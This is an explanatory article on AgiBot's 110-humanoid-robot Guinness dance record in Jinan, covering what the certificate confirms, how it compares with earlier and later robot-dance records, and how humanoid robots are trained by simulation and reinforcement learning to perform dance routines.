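# The 110-robot dance record in Jinan: how it was done and what it shows about deploying humanoid robots

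## The dance in Jinan on 24 October 2026

On 24 October 2026, 110 humanoid robots danced together in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province in eastern China, and set a Guinness World Records title for the most humanoid robots dancing simultaneously. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, built the robots and organised the attempt. All 110 were the same full-size, two-legged model, the Expedition A3 (Yuanzheng A3 in Chinese). Their number was exceeded 24 days later, on 17 November, when 151 robots danced in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *151 dancing humanoid robots set a Guinness World Record in Shenzhen* (2026).

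AgiBot and much of the Chinese press presented the dance as more than entertainment. *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, opened with the claim that China's humanoid robot industry is moving from demonstrations of single machines toward large-scale coordinated deployment. How well the dance supports that claim depends partly on what the robots did and on who was in a position to know.

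### The performance

The 110 robots danced for more than five minutes at the Yellow River International Convention and Exhibition Center, according to *110 humanoid robots set dance world record* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The fullest account of the routine is 浦东观察's *110台人形机器人同台起舞，智元远征A3创吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026), from a news account in Pudong, AgiBot's home district in Shanghai. The robots danced in unison, made a wave pattern and formed the digits of a countdown, walking to new positions on the floor in between. These changes of formation are a different problem from dancing on the spot, because each robot has to track its own position and avoid its neighbours.

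AgiBot also used the event to show how the A3 gets into position. The robot folds into a transport case, and 浦东观察 described robots that came out of their cases, determined their positions and took their assigned places without anyone carrying them. The article has no figure for how many of the 110 did this.

It is slightly unclear whether the robots danced indoors or outdoors. 浦东观察 described open ground, interference from sunlight, and people walking around who blocked the positioning signals. *110 robotów zatańczyło jednocześnie. Padł rekord Guinnessa* (2026), a report on Wiedza o Chinach, a Polish news site about China, includes a photograph from AgiBot that it describes as showing rows of robots in a hall. A large exhibition hall with daylight and spectators would fit both descriptions.

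An adjudicator from Guinness World Records watched the attempt and handed over the certificate, but confirmed only the count and the title. The final confirmed number was 110, according to *智元在山东济南组织110台人形机器人同时跳舞，创下吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026), a report by the technology site IT之家 that drew on Shandong's Qilu Evening News. The report also said the robots passed with zero errors, as did 徐 and 张 (2026) in *视频｜百台机器人齐舞，挑战吉尼斯！*, a short video item for the Yangtse Evening Post in neighbouring Jiangsu province. Neither attributed this claim to the adjudicator or explained what would have counted as an error.

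The technical claims come from AgiBot. Wang Chuang, a partner and senior vice-president, said at the event that all the robots were mass-production machines and that none was a specially tuned demonstration unit. Wang said the production line gives every robot the same joint zero positions, the same torques and the same library of movements. A joint's zero position is the angle from which the robot measures all the joint's other angles. If this angle differs by a few degrees between two robots, the same command will put their arms in visibly different places. AgiBot also claimed that LinkBots, its software for directing many robots as a group, kept timing accurate to milliseconds. It said ultra-wideband (UWB) radio, which measures distance by the travel time of short pulses, helped keep positions accurate to centimetres. The press repeated these figures without adding measurements.

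Some details, including the duration and the statements about human control, come from journalists. 于, 冯 and 吴 (2026) also reported in *上百台人形机器人同时跳舞，刷新吉尼斯世界纪录！*, for the Shandong outlet Lightning News, that the robots came from a production base in Shandong.

The outlets probably did not all report independently. Global Times and 浦东观察 list the same four kinds of movement in the same order, which suggests that both used a company text, and Global Times and Wiedza o Chinach both illustrated their reports with AgiBot's photographs. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that several reporters saw the same thing.

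The "flips" in Global Times's English version of that shared list may not have been somersaults. The Chinese word in 浦东观察, and in the item by 徐 and 张, is *fanzhuan* (翻转), which can mean flipping over but also turning or rotating. The usual Chinese word for a somersault is *kongfan* (空翻). Outlets that published video of the event described nothing acrobatic. Wiedza o Chinach, which carries the Yangtse Evening Post's footage, wrote of jumps and turns. The Italian broadcaster Rai News described coordinated arm movements and changes of formation in the text to its video, which the aggregator Zazoom reposted as *Lo spettacolo dei 110 robot ballerini* (2026). 于 and colleagues mentioned running and jumping.

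The reported somersaults were more likely turns. The A3 may well be capable of a somersault, since AgiBot said in April that it supports backflips, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot reveals technical details of new humanoid robot ahead of official launch* (2026). But a hundred full-size robots somersaulting at once would have been the most striking sight of the day, and reporters would probably have given it more than one word in a list.

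### AgiBot

Peng Zhihui, a former Huawei engineer, co-founded AgiBot (Zhiyuan in Chinese) in Shanghai in 2023 and is now its president and chief technology officer. By 2025 it was the world's largest supplier of humanoid robots. It shipped more than 5,100 of the about 13,000 shipped worldwide that year, or over 39 percent, according to figures from the market research firm Omdia reported in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

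That shipment total for humanoid robots may include robots that do not walk, because AgiBot's humanoid range includes models on wheels. AgiBot (2026) stated in a July press release that its 15,000th robot had left the production line in June, but that count may include the four-legged robots and commercial cleaning machines the company also makes. Its other products include the X2, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall for schools and laboratories, the G2 Max, a wheeled robot with strong arms for moving loads in factories, and a series of mechanical hands.

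AgiBot had already promoted its robots with public spectacles. In November 2025 its A2, an earlier full-size humanoid, set a Guinness record by walking 106.286 kilometres continuously, according to The Standard's *Chinese humanoid robots three day walk sets world record*. In February 2026 the company streamed a 60-minute gala in which robots performed dance, magic, comedy and music. AgiBot (2026) billed it as the first large live event led entirely by humanoid robots.

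At a product launch in July, Peng said that the industry should judge robots by whether companies can manufacture, deliver and integrate them reliably, and no longer by "whether a robot can complete an impressive demonstration once". In Jinan, Wang tried to link demonstration and delivery, telling the audience that the demonstration site was the delivery site. AgiBot said that the 110 robots would go on to work in tourism, public services, research and education.

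### The Expedition A3

AgiBot released technical details of the A3 in April 2026, shortly before the launch, and advertised the robot as "born for the stage". The A3 is mainly a machine for entertainment and commercial performances, so the dance in Jinan was close to its intended use. The figures below come from AgiBot's technical documentation, *Expedition A3 Overview*, and its product page for the robot.

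| Feature | Expedition A3 |
|---|---|
| Height, width, depth | 173 × 52 × 30 cm |
| Weight | about 55 kg |
| Powered joints, without hands | 31 (neck 2, waist 3, each arm 7, each leg 6) |
| Battery | two packs, 1,152 watt-hours in total |
| Battery life | up to 10 hours |
| Charging time | up to 2 hours |
| Peak power | 12 kilowatts |
| Rated load per arm | 5 kg |
| Design life | up to 3 years |

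The reports from Jinan name the A3, which is a separate robot from the A3 Ultra that AgiBot announced in July 2026. The Ultra is almost the same height as the A3, at 1.74 metres, but it weighs 60 kilograms, has 51 powered joints and runs for up to eight hours.

A humanoid robot moves using electric motors in its joints. Each independent way it can move is called a degree of freedom, and usually corresponds to one powered joint. A human-like knee has one, because it only bends and straightens, while the A3's hip has three. A joint's strength is measured by its torque, or turning force. *AGIBOT A3*, a datasheet from the reseller RBTX, lists a peak torque of 320 newton metres, enough to hold about 33 kilograms at the end of a one-metre lever.

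AgiBot's documentation gives a maximum speed of 1.2 metres per second, but on its store page the company advertises walking at up to 1.8 metres per second and running at up to 5. The lower figure may be a limit for autonomous navigation.

A walking robot typically has a sensor in each joint that measures the joint's angle, and an inertial measurement unit in its torso that detects tilt and rotation, as the inner ear does in people. It needs both to stay upright. The A3 also has a pair of cameras in its head to view its surroundings, and it uses satellite positioning and UWB radio to determine its position on a stage or in a park.

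The A3 carries two small computers, each with an eight-core processor from the Chinese chipmaker Rockchip. One does the heavier computing. The other mainly handles interaction with people, through speech and the display. It also handles the robot's external communication over Wi-Fi, with 5G as backup.

The onboard computer of a modern humanoid usually runs a policy, a neural network trained to turn the robot's sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Engineers commonly train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good behaviour. If a robot lands from a jump leaning too far forward, the inertial sensor registers the tilt, the policy computes new commands for the ankles, knees and hips, and the motors carry them out before the robot falls. All of this has to happen inside the robot because a wireless network could lag at the wrong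 moment.

The A3's ten-hour battery figure is a poor guide to how long it can dance. To last ten hours on 1,152 watt-hours, the robot can draw only about 115 watts on average. Its peak power is roughly a hundred times higher, which would drain the battery in less than six minutes. It needs that much power only briefly, such as when it pushes off for a jump, but a routine full of jumps will still use far more energy than standing and talking to visitors. AgiBot notes that endurance depends on the workload. The company bases its claim of 24-hour operation on battery swaps, which staff can do in ten seconds without switching the robot off.

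### What "no real-time human control" means

According to Xinhua, the robots danced with "no real-time human control". 徐 and 张 wrote that one person with one computer could direct a hundred robots. Both statements can be true because a person can direct a show without controlling the dancers while they dance.

Most of the human work would come before the music starts. The A3's group-control software, which directs many robots from one system, runs on an ordinary Windows, macOS or Linux computer, according to RBTX. A user sets the robots' movements, facial expressions, speech and formations in the software, and one operator can then start the whole group from that computer. This fits the remark in 浦东观察 that the robots performed the dance, the wave and the countdown "on instruction". Once the routine is running, each robot follows its part and keeps its own balance, while the shared system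 keeps the group together. The operator does not need to steer any robot, and could not steer 110 of them by hand when each has 31 joints.

This account is an inference from how the product works. It fits both reports, but it does not establish what the operator in Jinan did from minute to minute.

By Xinhua's account, nobody was teleoperating the robots in Jinan. In teleoperation, a robot reproduces an operator's movements in real time, as AgiBot's boxing robot did at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

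The phrase means only that no one controlled the robots in real time. They performed a routine that people had composed, and they depended on one another's timing and on the software that coordinated them, in a system Rai News described as centralised control. Xinhua's wording also does not rule out a person standing by to stop the show or remove a robot that was about to fall.

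## What the record counts, and the records before and after it

The press reported only one outside check on the Jinan dance, the Guinness adjudicator's count, and AgiBot almost certainly paid for it. The meaning of the figure of 110 depends on rules that Guinness wrote for this one title and has not published.

### How a record attempt works

Every Guinness World Records title must be based on a single measurable quantity, such as length, weight or number, and other people must be able to attempt it under the same rules and beat it. Guinness rejects titles based on opinion, such as "most beautiful", so a dance record cannot depend on how well anyone dances. If a title is new and has no earlier mark to beat, Guinness requires what it calls a challenging minimum.

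Once Guinness approves an idea, it sends the applicant written guidelines for the record. These cover who may attempt it, the rules, how it is measured and what evidence the applicant must provide, according to Guinness World Records' *How are records measured?*. Most applicants upload their evidence for staff to review. Applicants can pay extra to have an adjudicator at the event, who goes through the guidelines with the organisers, watches the attempt, checks the measurements and announces the result on the spot. Breaking a rule can disqualify the whole attempt, but in earlier robot dances the adjudicators left out the robots that fell or stopped and certified the rest.

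An individual can apply for a Guinness World Records title for free and may wait up to 12 weeks for the guidelines. A business has to use a paid consultancy, which quotes a fee for each case, according to Guinness World Records' *Business solutions FAQs*. The consultancy helps clients find a suitable title, sells them licences to use the Guinness name and logos, and sends the full guidelines only after they have signed a contract. Individuals also have to apply before they can read the guidelines, according to Guinness World Records' *How to apply for a record*, so nobody can simply look up the rules for the Jinan title.

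The fee is a weak reason to doubt the count, because a false total would be fairly easy to catch on video and would damage the name that Guinness licenses. The fee matters more for the choice of title. In *Record-breaking Marketing Solutions*, Guinness World Records' consultancy offers to find brands an official title that meets their objectives, and a company that can help choose which record it attempts has a good chance of setting it.

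### Dancing robots from 2016 to 2018

Robots first set a Guinness dance record in 2016, under the title "most robots dancing simultaneously". Four organisers held the title in turn over the next two years, all with robots about knee-high to an adult.

| Date and place | Robots counted | Model and height | Control | Robots disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016, Shenzhen | 540 | Alpha 1S, 39.8 cm | not reported | none reported |
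| July 2016, Qingdao | 1,007 | QRC-2, 43.8 cm | one mobile phone | 33 of 1,040 |
| August 2017, Guangzhou | 1,069 | Dobi, 43 to 46 cm | one group-control system | 31 of 1,100 |
| February 2018, Rome | 1,372 | Alpha 1S, 39.8 cm | not reported | number not reported |

The first record was set at a televised Spring Festival gala, where 540 robots danced behind the singer Sun Nan. They were Alpha 1S robots, which weigh about 1.5 kilograms each and were designed by the Chinese company UBTECH for family entertainment. Swatman's Guinness article *Watch 540 robots perform flawless record-breaking dance routine for Chinese TV show* reported that 24 technicians set up the robots, which kept perfect time with the music.

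Ever Win, a company in Qingdao, almost doubled the number less than six months later at the city's beer festival. Swatman's *1,007 dancing robots break world record in China* says each robot had to dance for a full minute to count. Business Insider's *1,007 synchronized dancing robots just broke a world record* reports that 1,040 robots started, which agrees with the 33 disqualifications reported in Leadem's *Watch 1,000 Robots Dance in Unison*. Some of the 33 fell and others did not dance at all. One mobile phone controlled the whole group, and Ever Win's chief technology officer said the robots had special encryption technology to reduce interference from nearby phones and Bluetooth devices.

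In Guangzhou, WL Intelligent Technology programmed all its robots through one group-control system, Guinness World Records reported. The model, Dobi, cost just over $200 and weighed a little over two kilograms, according to Brown's *Watch 1,069 Dancing Robots Break a World Record*. Officials walked around to check that the robots kept to the beat. Of the 1,100 robots that started, 1,069 finished. Digital Trends attributed all 31 losses to falls, but IBTimes UK's *Watch 1,069 dancing robots set a new Guinness World Record* reported that a few robots never danced and others fell and continued the routine on their backs. A robot that dances on its back is probably playing back a fixed series of joint positions, with no way of detecting that it has fallen.

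The Italian telecoms company TIM took the title in Rome on 1 February 2018 with 1,372 robots, again the Alpha 1S model, while filming a television show about robots that learn to dance. The adjudicator checked that all the robots were dancing at the same time and discounted any that fell, according to Swatman's *Watch more than 1,300 robots dance simultaneously to break a world record*. Guinness did not report how many were discounted. TIM still holds the title in the official entry, Guinness World Records' *Most robots dancing simultaneously*.

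### Why 110 robots could be a record

More than twelve times as many robots danced in Rome as in Jinan. The word "humanoid" in the Jinan title does not explain how 110 could be a record, because the Alpha 1S robots in Rome were also humanoid, and Swatman called them that. If the Jinan title covered every robot with a head, two arms and two legs, AgiBot would have needed at least 1,373 to set the record.

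The Jinan guidelines therefore probably contain a condition that the small robots don't meet, most likely a minimum height. Robots in the Shenzhen attempt in November reportedly had to be taller than 80 centimetres, about twice the height of an Alpha 1S. Guinness may have applied the same limit in Jinan, but without the guidelines this is a guess. The A3 would have exceeded that limit by more than 90 centimetres. The Shenzhen robots reportedly also had to be commercially available models, but that requirement would not have excluded the Alpha 1S or Dobi, since both were consumer products.

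Separating large robots from small ones is reasonable because size changes the difficulty of the task. The A3 is about 37 times as heavy as the Alpha 1S and more than four times as tall, so it releases roughly 160 times as much energy when it topples. It also has 31 powered joints to coordinate, compared with 16 for the Alpha 1S. If the length and width of the floor space a robot needs are proportional to its height, 110 A3s take up as much floor as about 2,000 Alpha 1S robots. An organiser with $200 machines can line up a few dozen more than it needs and let some fall over, but this would be a much worse plan with full-size robots.

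The Jinan dance probably set the first record in the new category, although neither Guinness nor AgiBot has publicly confirmed this. Global Times and Xinhua both wrote that the robots set a record but named no earlier holder, which would be an odd omission if AgiBot had beaten someone. The Shandong report by 于 and colleagues is less clear, because its headline uses the verb *shuaxin* (刷新), which usually means breaking an existing record, while its first sentence describes the record as "born" (*dansheng*, 诞生) in Jinan. The report's wording is a poor guide, though, since it also leaves "humanoid" out of the record's title, which cannot be right while TIM's record of 1,372 robots stands.

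If the category was new, AgiBot only had to reach the minimum Guinness set, not beat an earlier record. That minimum is not public either, so it is unclear whether the 110 robots passed it easily or barely.

### The 151 robots in Shenzhen

On 17 November 2026, shortly before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders met in Shenzhen, 151 humanoid robots took part in a record attempt in the city's Longgang district. It was part of a robot carnival held under the name of CCTV Finance, a division of China's state broadcaster, and a Guinness official, Xiong Wen, confirmed the result on site. *Книга рекордов Гиннесса такого ещё не видела* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the fullest account of the rules. Besides setting the limits on height and commercial availability, the rules let groups of robots perform in turn within 60 minutes, provided each group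 danced in unison for at least one minute. The total of 151 is therefore a sum over several performances, and the robots did not all have to dance at once.

Other accounts contradict this. Galluccio (2026), in *Robot umanoidi da Guinness*, wrote that all 151 robots moved at the same moment and none dropped out. 小珍视角 (2026), in *深圳151台机器人齐舞破吉尼斯纪录 科技大秀震撼全球*, a post on the portal China.com, described 151 robots that lined up neatly, danced in step and rearranged themselves to spell "APEC".

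Antipov's version is more convincing because it explains the one-hour limit reported in Chinese state media. Xinhua described the achievement as the most humanoid robots "dancing" within one hour. *151 humanoide Roboter tanzen zum Weltrekord in Shenzhen!* (王, 2026), on the state portal China.org.cn, also mentioned the hour. A one-hour limit would serve little purpose if all the robots danced at once. The letters also fit with dancing in turns, since a single group could have formed them.

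Shenzhen's record therefore probably falls under a different title from Jinan's, in which case AgiBot still holds its title. The main evidence to the contrary is a short item in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Танцующие китайские роботы попали в Книгу рекордов Гиннесса* (2026), which cited the French newspaper Le Figaro as reporting that a Guinness official had confirmed a number above the previous record of 110. The item carries limited weight because it also called the event the first time that humanoid robots had taken part in setting a world record, when they had done so several years earlier.

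The figure of 110 also appears in Antipov and Galluccio, but as the number the organisers had hoped to reach. Beating Jinan would have required 111. Guinness may have taken the Jinan result as the minimum for a new title, or journalists may not have distinguished carefully between matching a record and breaking it.

The distinction has some commercial importance. Guinness World Records says it ends a holder's licence to use the Record Holder logo when someone breaks the record. Because the two titles are separate, both sets of organisers can keep advertising theirs.

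Reports also differ on which robots danced. The 151 robots were not all T800s, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese company EngineAI, though Kommersant named only that model and described it as leading the group. Antipov counted 20 T800s and wrote that groups of Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X2 joined them. Akten (2026), in *Çin'de 151 İnsansı Robot Guinness Rekoru Kırdı*, listed the same three models, and Galluccio also described a team from several companies. These writers may have shared a source. The emphasis on the T800 is easy to explain, since EngineAI was using the event as its first public demonstration of controlling full-size T800s as a group.

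The T800 is 173 centimetres tall, the same as the A3, but weighs about 75 kilograms. The X2 and the G1 are much smaller. If the 20 T800s were the only full-size robots in Shenzhen, Jinan had more than five times as many, all dancing at once. Shenzhen used more robots in total, but they were probably easier to coordinate.

The record also did not require one system to direct robots from competing makers. Each group could have run on its own manufacturer's software, because the rules only required the robots within a group to dance together. EngineAI claims that its system keeps timing accurate to milliseconds and can coordinate more than a hundred robots. However, as Antipov pointed out, the company has not published details of how the robots communicate, avoid collisions or respond to a lost connection.

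### What a certificate confirms

The certificate from Jinan confirms that 110 robots met Guinness's conditions and danced at the same time for as long as the rules required. The rules in Qingdao required one minute. Antipov put the Jinan routine at 5 minutes and 43 seconds, but it is unclear how much of it a robot had to complete to count.

Companies tend to treat a title as evidence of more than this. Guinness's marketing includes a testimonial from a manager at LG Electronics, who said a record helped to "clearly prove" the advanced technology in one of its washing machines. AgiBot and much of the press similarly treated the dance as a sign of readiness for large-scale deployment.

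The record is for the number of robots dancing, regardless of what controls them. Guinness certified 1,007 robots in Qingdao that all took their instructions from one phone, and it would presumably also have certified them if each had improvised its steps. Xinhua's statement about real-time human control in Jinan is therefore not part of the record title.

The count also largely leaves out reliability, because the adjudicator deducts robots that fail. In Qingdao, the organisers started with 1,040 robots and finished with 1,007, but the title would have been the same if they had started with 1,307 and 300 had failed. Press reports said that the Jinan robots made no errors. The final count of exactly 110 slightly supports this, because it looks more like a planned number than Qingdao's 1,007 or the 1,069 left from 1,100 in Guangzhou. But AgiBot could have had spare robots on the floor, and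 reports of the event do not give a starting number.

A certificate can be evidence of what kind of robot was used if the record's rules specify it, as the Shenzhen rules did by requiring commercially available models. A similar rule in Jinan would lend some support to AgiBot's statement that it used ordinary production robots, but it would not show that they are useful for anything besides dancing. The Alpha 1S, a 40-centimetre entertainment robot, still holds the title with the largest number of robots.

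AgiBot's 106-kilometre walking record has similar limits. Its A2 robot left Suzhou on the evening of 10 November 2025 and reached the Bund, Shanghai's historic waterfront, on 13 November. It averaged roughly 2 kilometres per hour over those two to three days, less than half a person's normal walking pace.

The A2 also needed several battery replacements on the way, as its battery lasts about three hours, according to heise's *Humanoid Robot Agibot A2 Walks Over 100 km in One Go*. AgiBot did not disclose how many, but if the robot stayed switched on throughout, it would have needed at least 15. The certified distance therefore does not show that an A2 could cover 100 kilometres unattended.

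Even so, the walk is better evidence of endurance than the dance. The A2's walk took at least two days, while each A3 in Jinan danced for less than six minutes. The 110 performances add up to about ten and a half hours.

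## How a humanoid robot learns a dance routine

AgiBot has not disclosed how it trained the robots for the Jinan routine. 浦东观察 and IT之家 credited the performance to LinkBots and UWB radio, which keep a group of robots in time and in position but are not used to train their dance movements. Published research is still a useful guide because researchers now have a standard method. They record a human dancer, retarget the movement to the robot's body, train a policy in simulation to follow it, and run that policy on the real robot.

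*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) documents this process for a single dance, including the robot's falls. The robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the dance was a 43-second Awa Odori, a festival dance from Tokushima, Japan. The G1 and the A3 each have 29 powered joints in their arms, legs and waist, and the A3 has two more in its neck. But the G1 is much smaller and weighs only about 35 kilograms, so Shehata's results apply only roughly to the A3.

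### Why replaying joint angles is not enough

A toy robot such as the Alpha 1S can dance by playing back a fixed list of joint angles. Its feet are large for its height and its motors are strong for its weight, so it usually stays upright if the choreographer avoids big movements.

A full-size robot needs far more force to stay upright. When it leans, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about

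m · g · h · sin θ

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), h is the height of its centre of mass above its ankles, and θ is the angle of the lean. If the centre of mass is at 55 percent of the robot's height, a lean of five degrees puts about 45 newton metres on the A3's ankles and about 0.3 on those of an Alpha 1S.

Stronger motors solve only part of the problem, because the ankles can push the robot back upright only while its weight is over its feet. If the A3's feet reach 15 centimetres in front of its ankles, it can lean forward about nine degrees before it tips over its toes. Fast arm and leg movements reduce that angle.

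The robot therefore has to react while it dances. In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020), Yang, Yuan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to recover from pushes in several of the ways people do, such as pressing with the ankles, bending at the hips or taking a step. A fixed list of joint angles cannot include these reactions, because the choreographer does not know in advance when the robot will need them.

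Awa Odori leaves little room for error because dancers hold their arms above their heads, which raises the centre of mass, and repeatedly balance on one leg.

### Recording the dancer and retargeting the movement

Laboratories often record dancers by motion capture, in which several cameras follow markers on a performer's suit. Shehata instead used an ordinary instructional video shot with one camera. Software estimated the dancer's three-dimensional pose in each of 1,032 frames, at 24 frames per second. The software failed on a second video, of the men's version of the dance, because parts of the dancer's body were hidden from the camera.

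The robot cannot copy these poses directly because its limb proportions and joint limits differ from the dancer's. Retargeting usually relies on inverse kinematics, a calculation that finds the joint angles needed to put the hands, feet and other body parts in the right places. *HuMiT* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots remotely, describes this as an optimisation problem solved for each recorded clip. Shehata used GMR, a retargeting program that also keeps the feet on the ground and the joints within their limits.

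The result is a plain text file. Each frame is a row of 36 numbers: three for the robot's position, four for its orientation and 29 for its joint angles.

Retargeting accounts for geometry but not forces, so a retargeted dance can look right on a screen and still make a robot fall over in the first few seconds. The policy has to learn when to depart from the recording to stay upright.

### Training in simulation

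The training method goes back to DeepMimic, a 2018 paper by Xue Bin Peng and three colleagues. They used reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, where falls did no damage, to teach animated characters to imitate recorded human movements.

Researchers now train policies for real robots in much the same way. At each step, the simulator compares the robot's movement with the recording and gives the policy a reward for how closely they match. *HuMiT* and *CoDance* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that move with a human partner, both use rewards built from exponential terms. The usual form is

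r = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−eᵢ² / σᵢ²)

Here r is the reward at one moment, and Σᵢ adds the terms, numbered by i. The error eᵢ measures one kind of mismatch, such as the distance between the robot's trunk and its position in the recording. The weight wᵢ is the most that the term can contribute. The tolerance σᵢ sets how quickly the term shrinks as the error grows. An error equal to σᵢ reduces the term to 37 percent of its maximum.

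Shehata's reward had six of these terms. The last column gives the scores for version 10 of the policy, which Shehata used for the longest performances.

| What the term compares | Weight | Tolerance | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the trunk in the room | 0.5 | 0.3 m | 0.44 |
| Orientation of the trunk | 0.5 | 0.4 rad | 0.49 |
| Positions of the body parts | 1.0 | 0.3 m | 0.96 |
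| Orientations of the body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 rad | 0.88 |
| Speeds of the body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 0.94 |
| Turning speeds of the body parts | 1.0 | 3.14 rad/s | 0.90 |

In version 10, the trunk was on average 0.10 metres from its place in the recording. The first term therefore gives

0.5 × exp(−0.10² / 0.30²) = 0.5 × exp(−0.111) ≈ 0.447

which is close to the 0.44 in Shehata's logs. At an error of 0.30 metres the same term would be worth 0.18, and at 0.60 metres less than 0.01. A robot that has strayed that far gains almost nothing by coming a few centimetres closer, so the policy gets little guidance on how to return. This is one reason to stop an attempt and start another when the robot strays too far from the dance, as Shehata's simulator did.

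The reward also includes penalties for jerky commands, joints close to their limits and body parts that touch something they should not. By the end of Shehata's training, only the penalty for jerky commands still made a noticeable difference.

The simulator ran 2,048 copies of the robot at once. Each attempt lasted up to ten seconds and began at a random point in the dance, with extra practice on the difficult parts. After each short batch of practice, the learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that actions that had earned more reward became more likely. The first 30,000 rounds amounted to about 340 days of simulated dancing, which one consumer graphics card could simulate in about nine hours. Training for version 10 and its predecessors totalled about three and a half simulated years.

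The trained network is tiny by the standards of modern AI, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters. It takes in 160 numbers and returns 29, one for each joint, and can easily run 50 times a second on a robot's onboard computer.

### Preparing the policy for a real robot

A policy that dances well in simulation may fall over on a real floor, because no simulator reproduces a robot's motors, joints and feet exactly. *ASAP* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the reason agile movements are hard to transfer to real robots. Its method learns how the simulated and real robots differ and compensates for the difference.

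A more common approach is to vary the simulator, so that the policy has to work on many slightly different robots and floors. If the real robot falls within that range, the policy has a good chance of coping with it. Shehata varied:

- the friction of the floor, from 0.3 to 1.2
- the mass of each body part, by up to 15 percent
- the strength of the motors' response, by up to 20 percent
- the centre of mass, by up to 8 centimetres in each direction
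- the zero position of each joint, by up to 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.

The simulator also pushed the robot every three to six seconds. *HuMiT* lists many of the same variations, with larger changes in mass at the ends of the limbs to imitate small loads. Engineers often also vary the delay between a command and the motor's response, since a late correction can make a wobble worse.

Too much variation in training can make a policy worse. Shehata discarded one version trained with joint errors of up to 0.05 radians because it performed worse than its predecessor. A policy that has to work on a very wide range of robots may produce overly cautious movements or fail to learn the dance.

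### How the motors follow the policy

The policy does not set the force of each motor directly. It sends each joint a target angle, and a simple controller turns that target into torque:

τ = kₚ · (q* − q) − k_d · q̇

In this formula, τ is the torque, q* is the target angle, q is the measured angle and q̇ is how fast the joint is turning. The stiffness kₚ sets how hard the joint pulls towards its target, like a spring. The damping k_d resists movement, which keeps the joint from swinging past the target and back.

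Suppose an ankle has a stiffness of 150 newton metres per radian and a damping of 4 newton metre seconds per radian. If it is 0.1 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the motor produces 150 × 0.1 − 4 × 1 = 11 newton metres.

Ankle stiffness can determine whether the robot stands or falls. When Shehata tried to hold the G1 in a standing pose, it slowly collapsed with a forward ankle stiffness of 80 newton metres per radian, but stood with at least 150. For a 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above its ankles, gravity adds about 240 newton metres of torque per radian of lean, which the ankles must counter. Two ankles supply only 160 at the lower stiffness, but 300 at the higher one.

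While dancing, however, the G1's joints were much softer, with a stiffness of between 28 and 99 in the legs. Soft joints give way a little when a foot hits the floor, and the policy learns to use this to balance. It also learns to set targets beyond the angle it needs. At a stiffness of 99, a joint at rest produces 20 newton metres of torque only if its target is about 12 degrees from its current angle. The target angles therefore partly control force, which is another reason a recording of a dancer's joint angles cannot replace them.

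Shehata's worst software fault involved these motor settings, which the training program saved in the same file as the policy. Because the program varied the settings during training, it sometimes saved them incorrectly. The file loaded without an error message, but the robot trembled, veered off and fell. Shehata wrote a check that detects such files before anyone runs them on a robot. A company that copies one file to 110 robots would need a similar check, because a fault in the file would affect all of them.

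### What happened on the real floor

Shehata tested 11 versions on the real G1, each with one intended change from an earlier version. These were the main steps:

| Version | Main change | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original retargeted dance | Fell after about 10 seconds |
| 2 | Better choice of variations in the simulator | Finished twice on a foam mat while someone steadied it |
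| 3 | Errors in the robot's estimate of its position | Danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor, then fell while on one leg |
| 4 | Smaller movements | Finished, but looked unstable |
| 5 | Smaller movements, danced on the spot | Finished all three attempts, but fell at the abrupt ending |
| 6 | A still pose at the end | Finished the full 46 seconds and switched to walking control |
| 10 | A long routine made by repeating parts of the dance | Danced for 9.7 minutes |

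Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the real robot. In the simulator, version 1 completed 98.3 percent of its ten-second attempts and version 5 completed 99.7 percent. With version 1, the real robot fell at least three times and never finished the dance.

Even a success rate of 99.7 percent would be too low for a large group. The Jinan routine lasted about 34 ten-second periods. If each robot had a 0.3 percent chance of failing in each period, about 11 of the 110 would fail before the end. The simulator is harsher than a stage because it keeps pushing the robots, and a robot that strays too far from the dance counts as a failure even if it does not fall. Still, for a group to perform without errors, each robot would need to be far more reliable than a single successful video can show.

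Version 3 improved on version 2 because it was trained with less accurate simulated sensors. A robot estimates its own position partly from its joint and inertial sensors, and small errors build up over time. Version 2 treated the estimate as accurate, so the robot kept moving to correct errors that did not exist. For version 3, Shehata added a constant error, up to 15 centimetres in position, to each simulated attempt, and the policy learned to rely less on the estimate.

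This lowered the reward from about 40 to 35, out of a maximum of 50 for a ten-second attempt. By the reward formula, almost all of the drop comes from the two trunk terms, because the policy no longer kept the trunk as close to its place in the room. A team that chose its policy by reward alone would have rejected version 3, which performed better on the real floor.

The next improvements came from changing the dance. Shehata reduced the leg movements to half or less of their original size and kept the robot on the spot, but left the arm movements unchanged because they give Awa Odori its character. Each change took a short script and about two hours of further training. Changing the dance is a quick way to make a robot more reliable, so a company preparing a show has good reason to do it. A dance therefore shows only what a robot can do with movements its makers have chosen for it.

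The G1 also fell if it switched from dancing to walking while still moving. It used separate policies for the two, with very different motor stiffness. Version 6 solved this by ending the dance in a still pose. In Jinan the robots also alternated between dancing and walking to new positions, so AgiBot must either have solved the same problem or used one policy for both.

Version 10 did not fall during its 9.7-minute performance, but it ended about 1.5 metres behind where it started. Shehata had left out the position errors that helped version 3, so the policy probably followed its own drifting estimate again. At the same rate, a robot would drift almost 90 centimetres during the Jinan routine, more than the width of an A3.

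*CoDance* avoids corrections of this kind by moving the reference to the robot's current trunk position. This stops the robot from chasing a false position, but it also means the robot won't return to its proper place if it drifts. Robots dancing in formation would still need an external source of position data.

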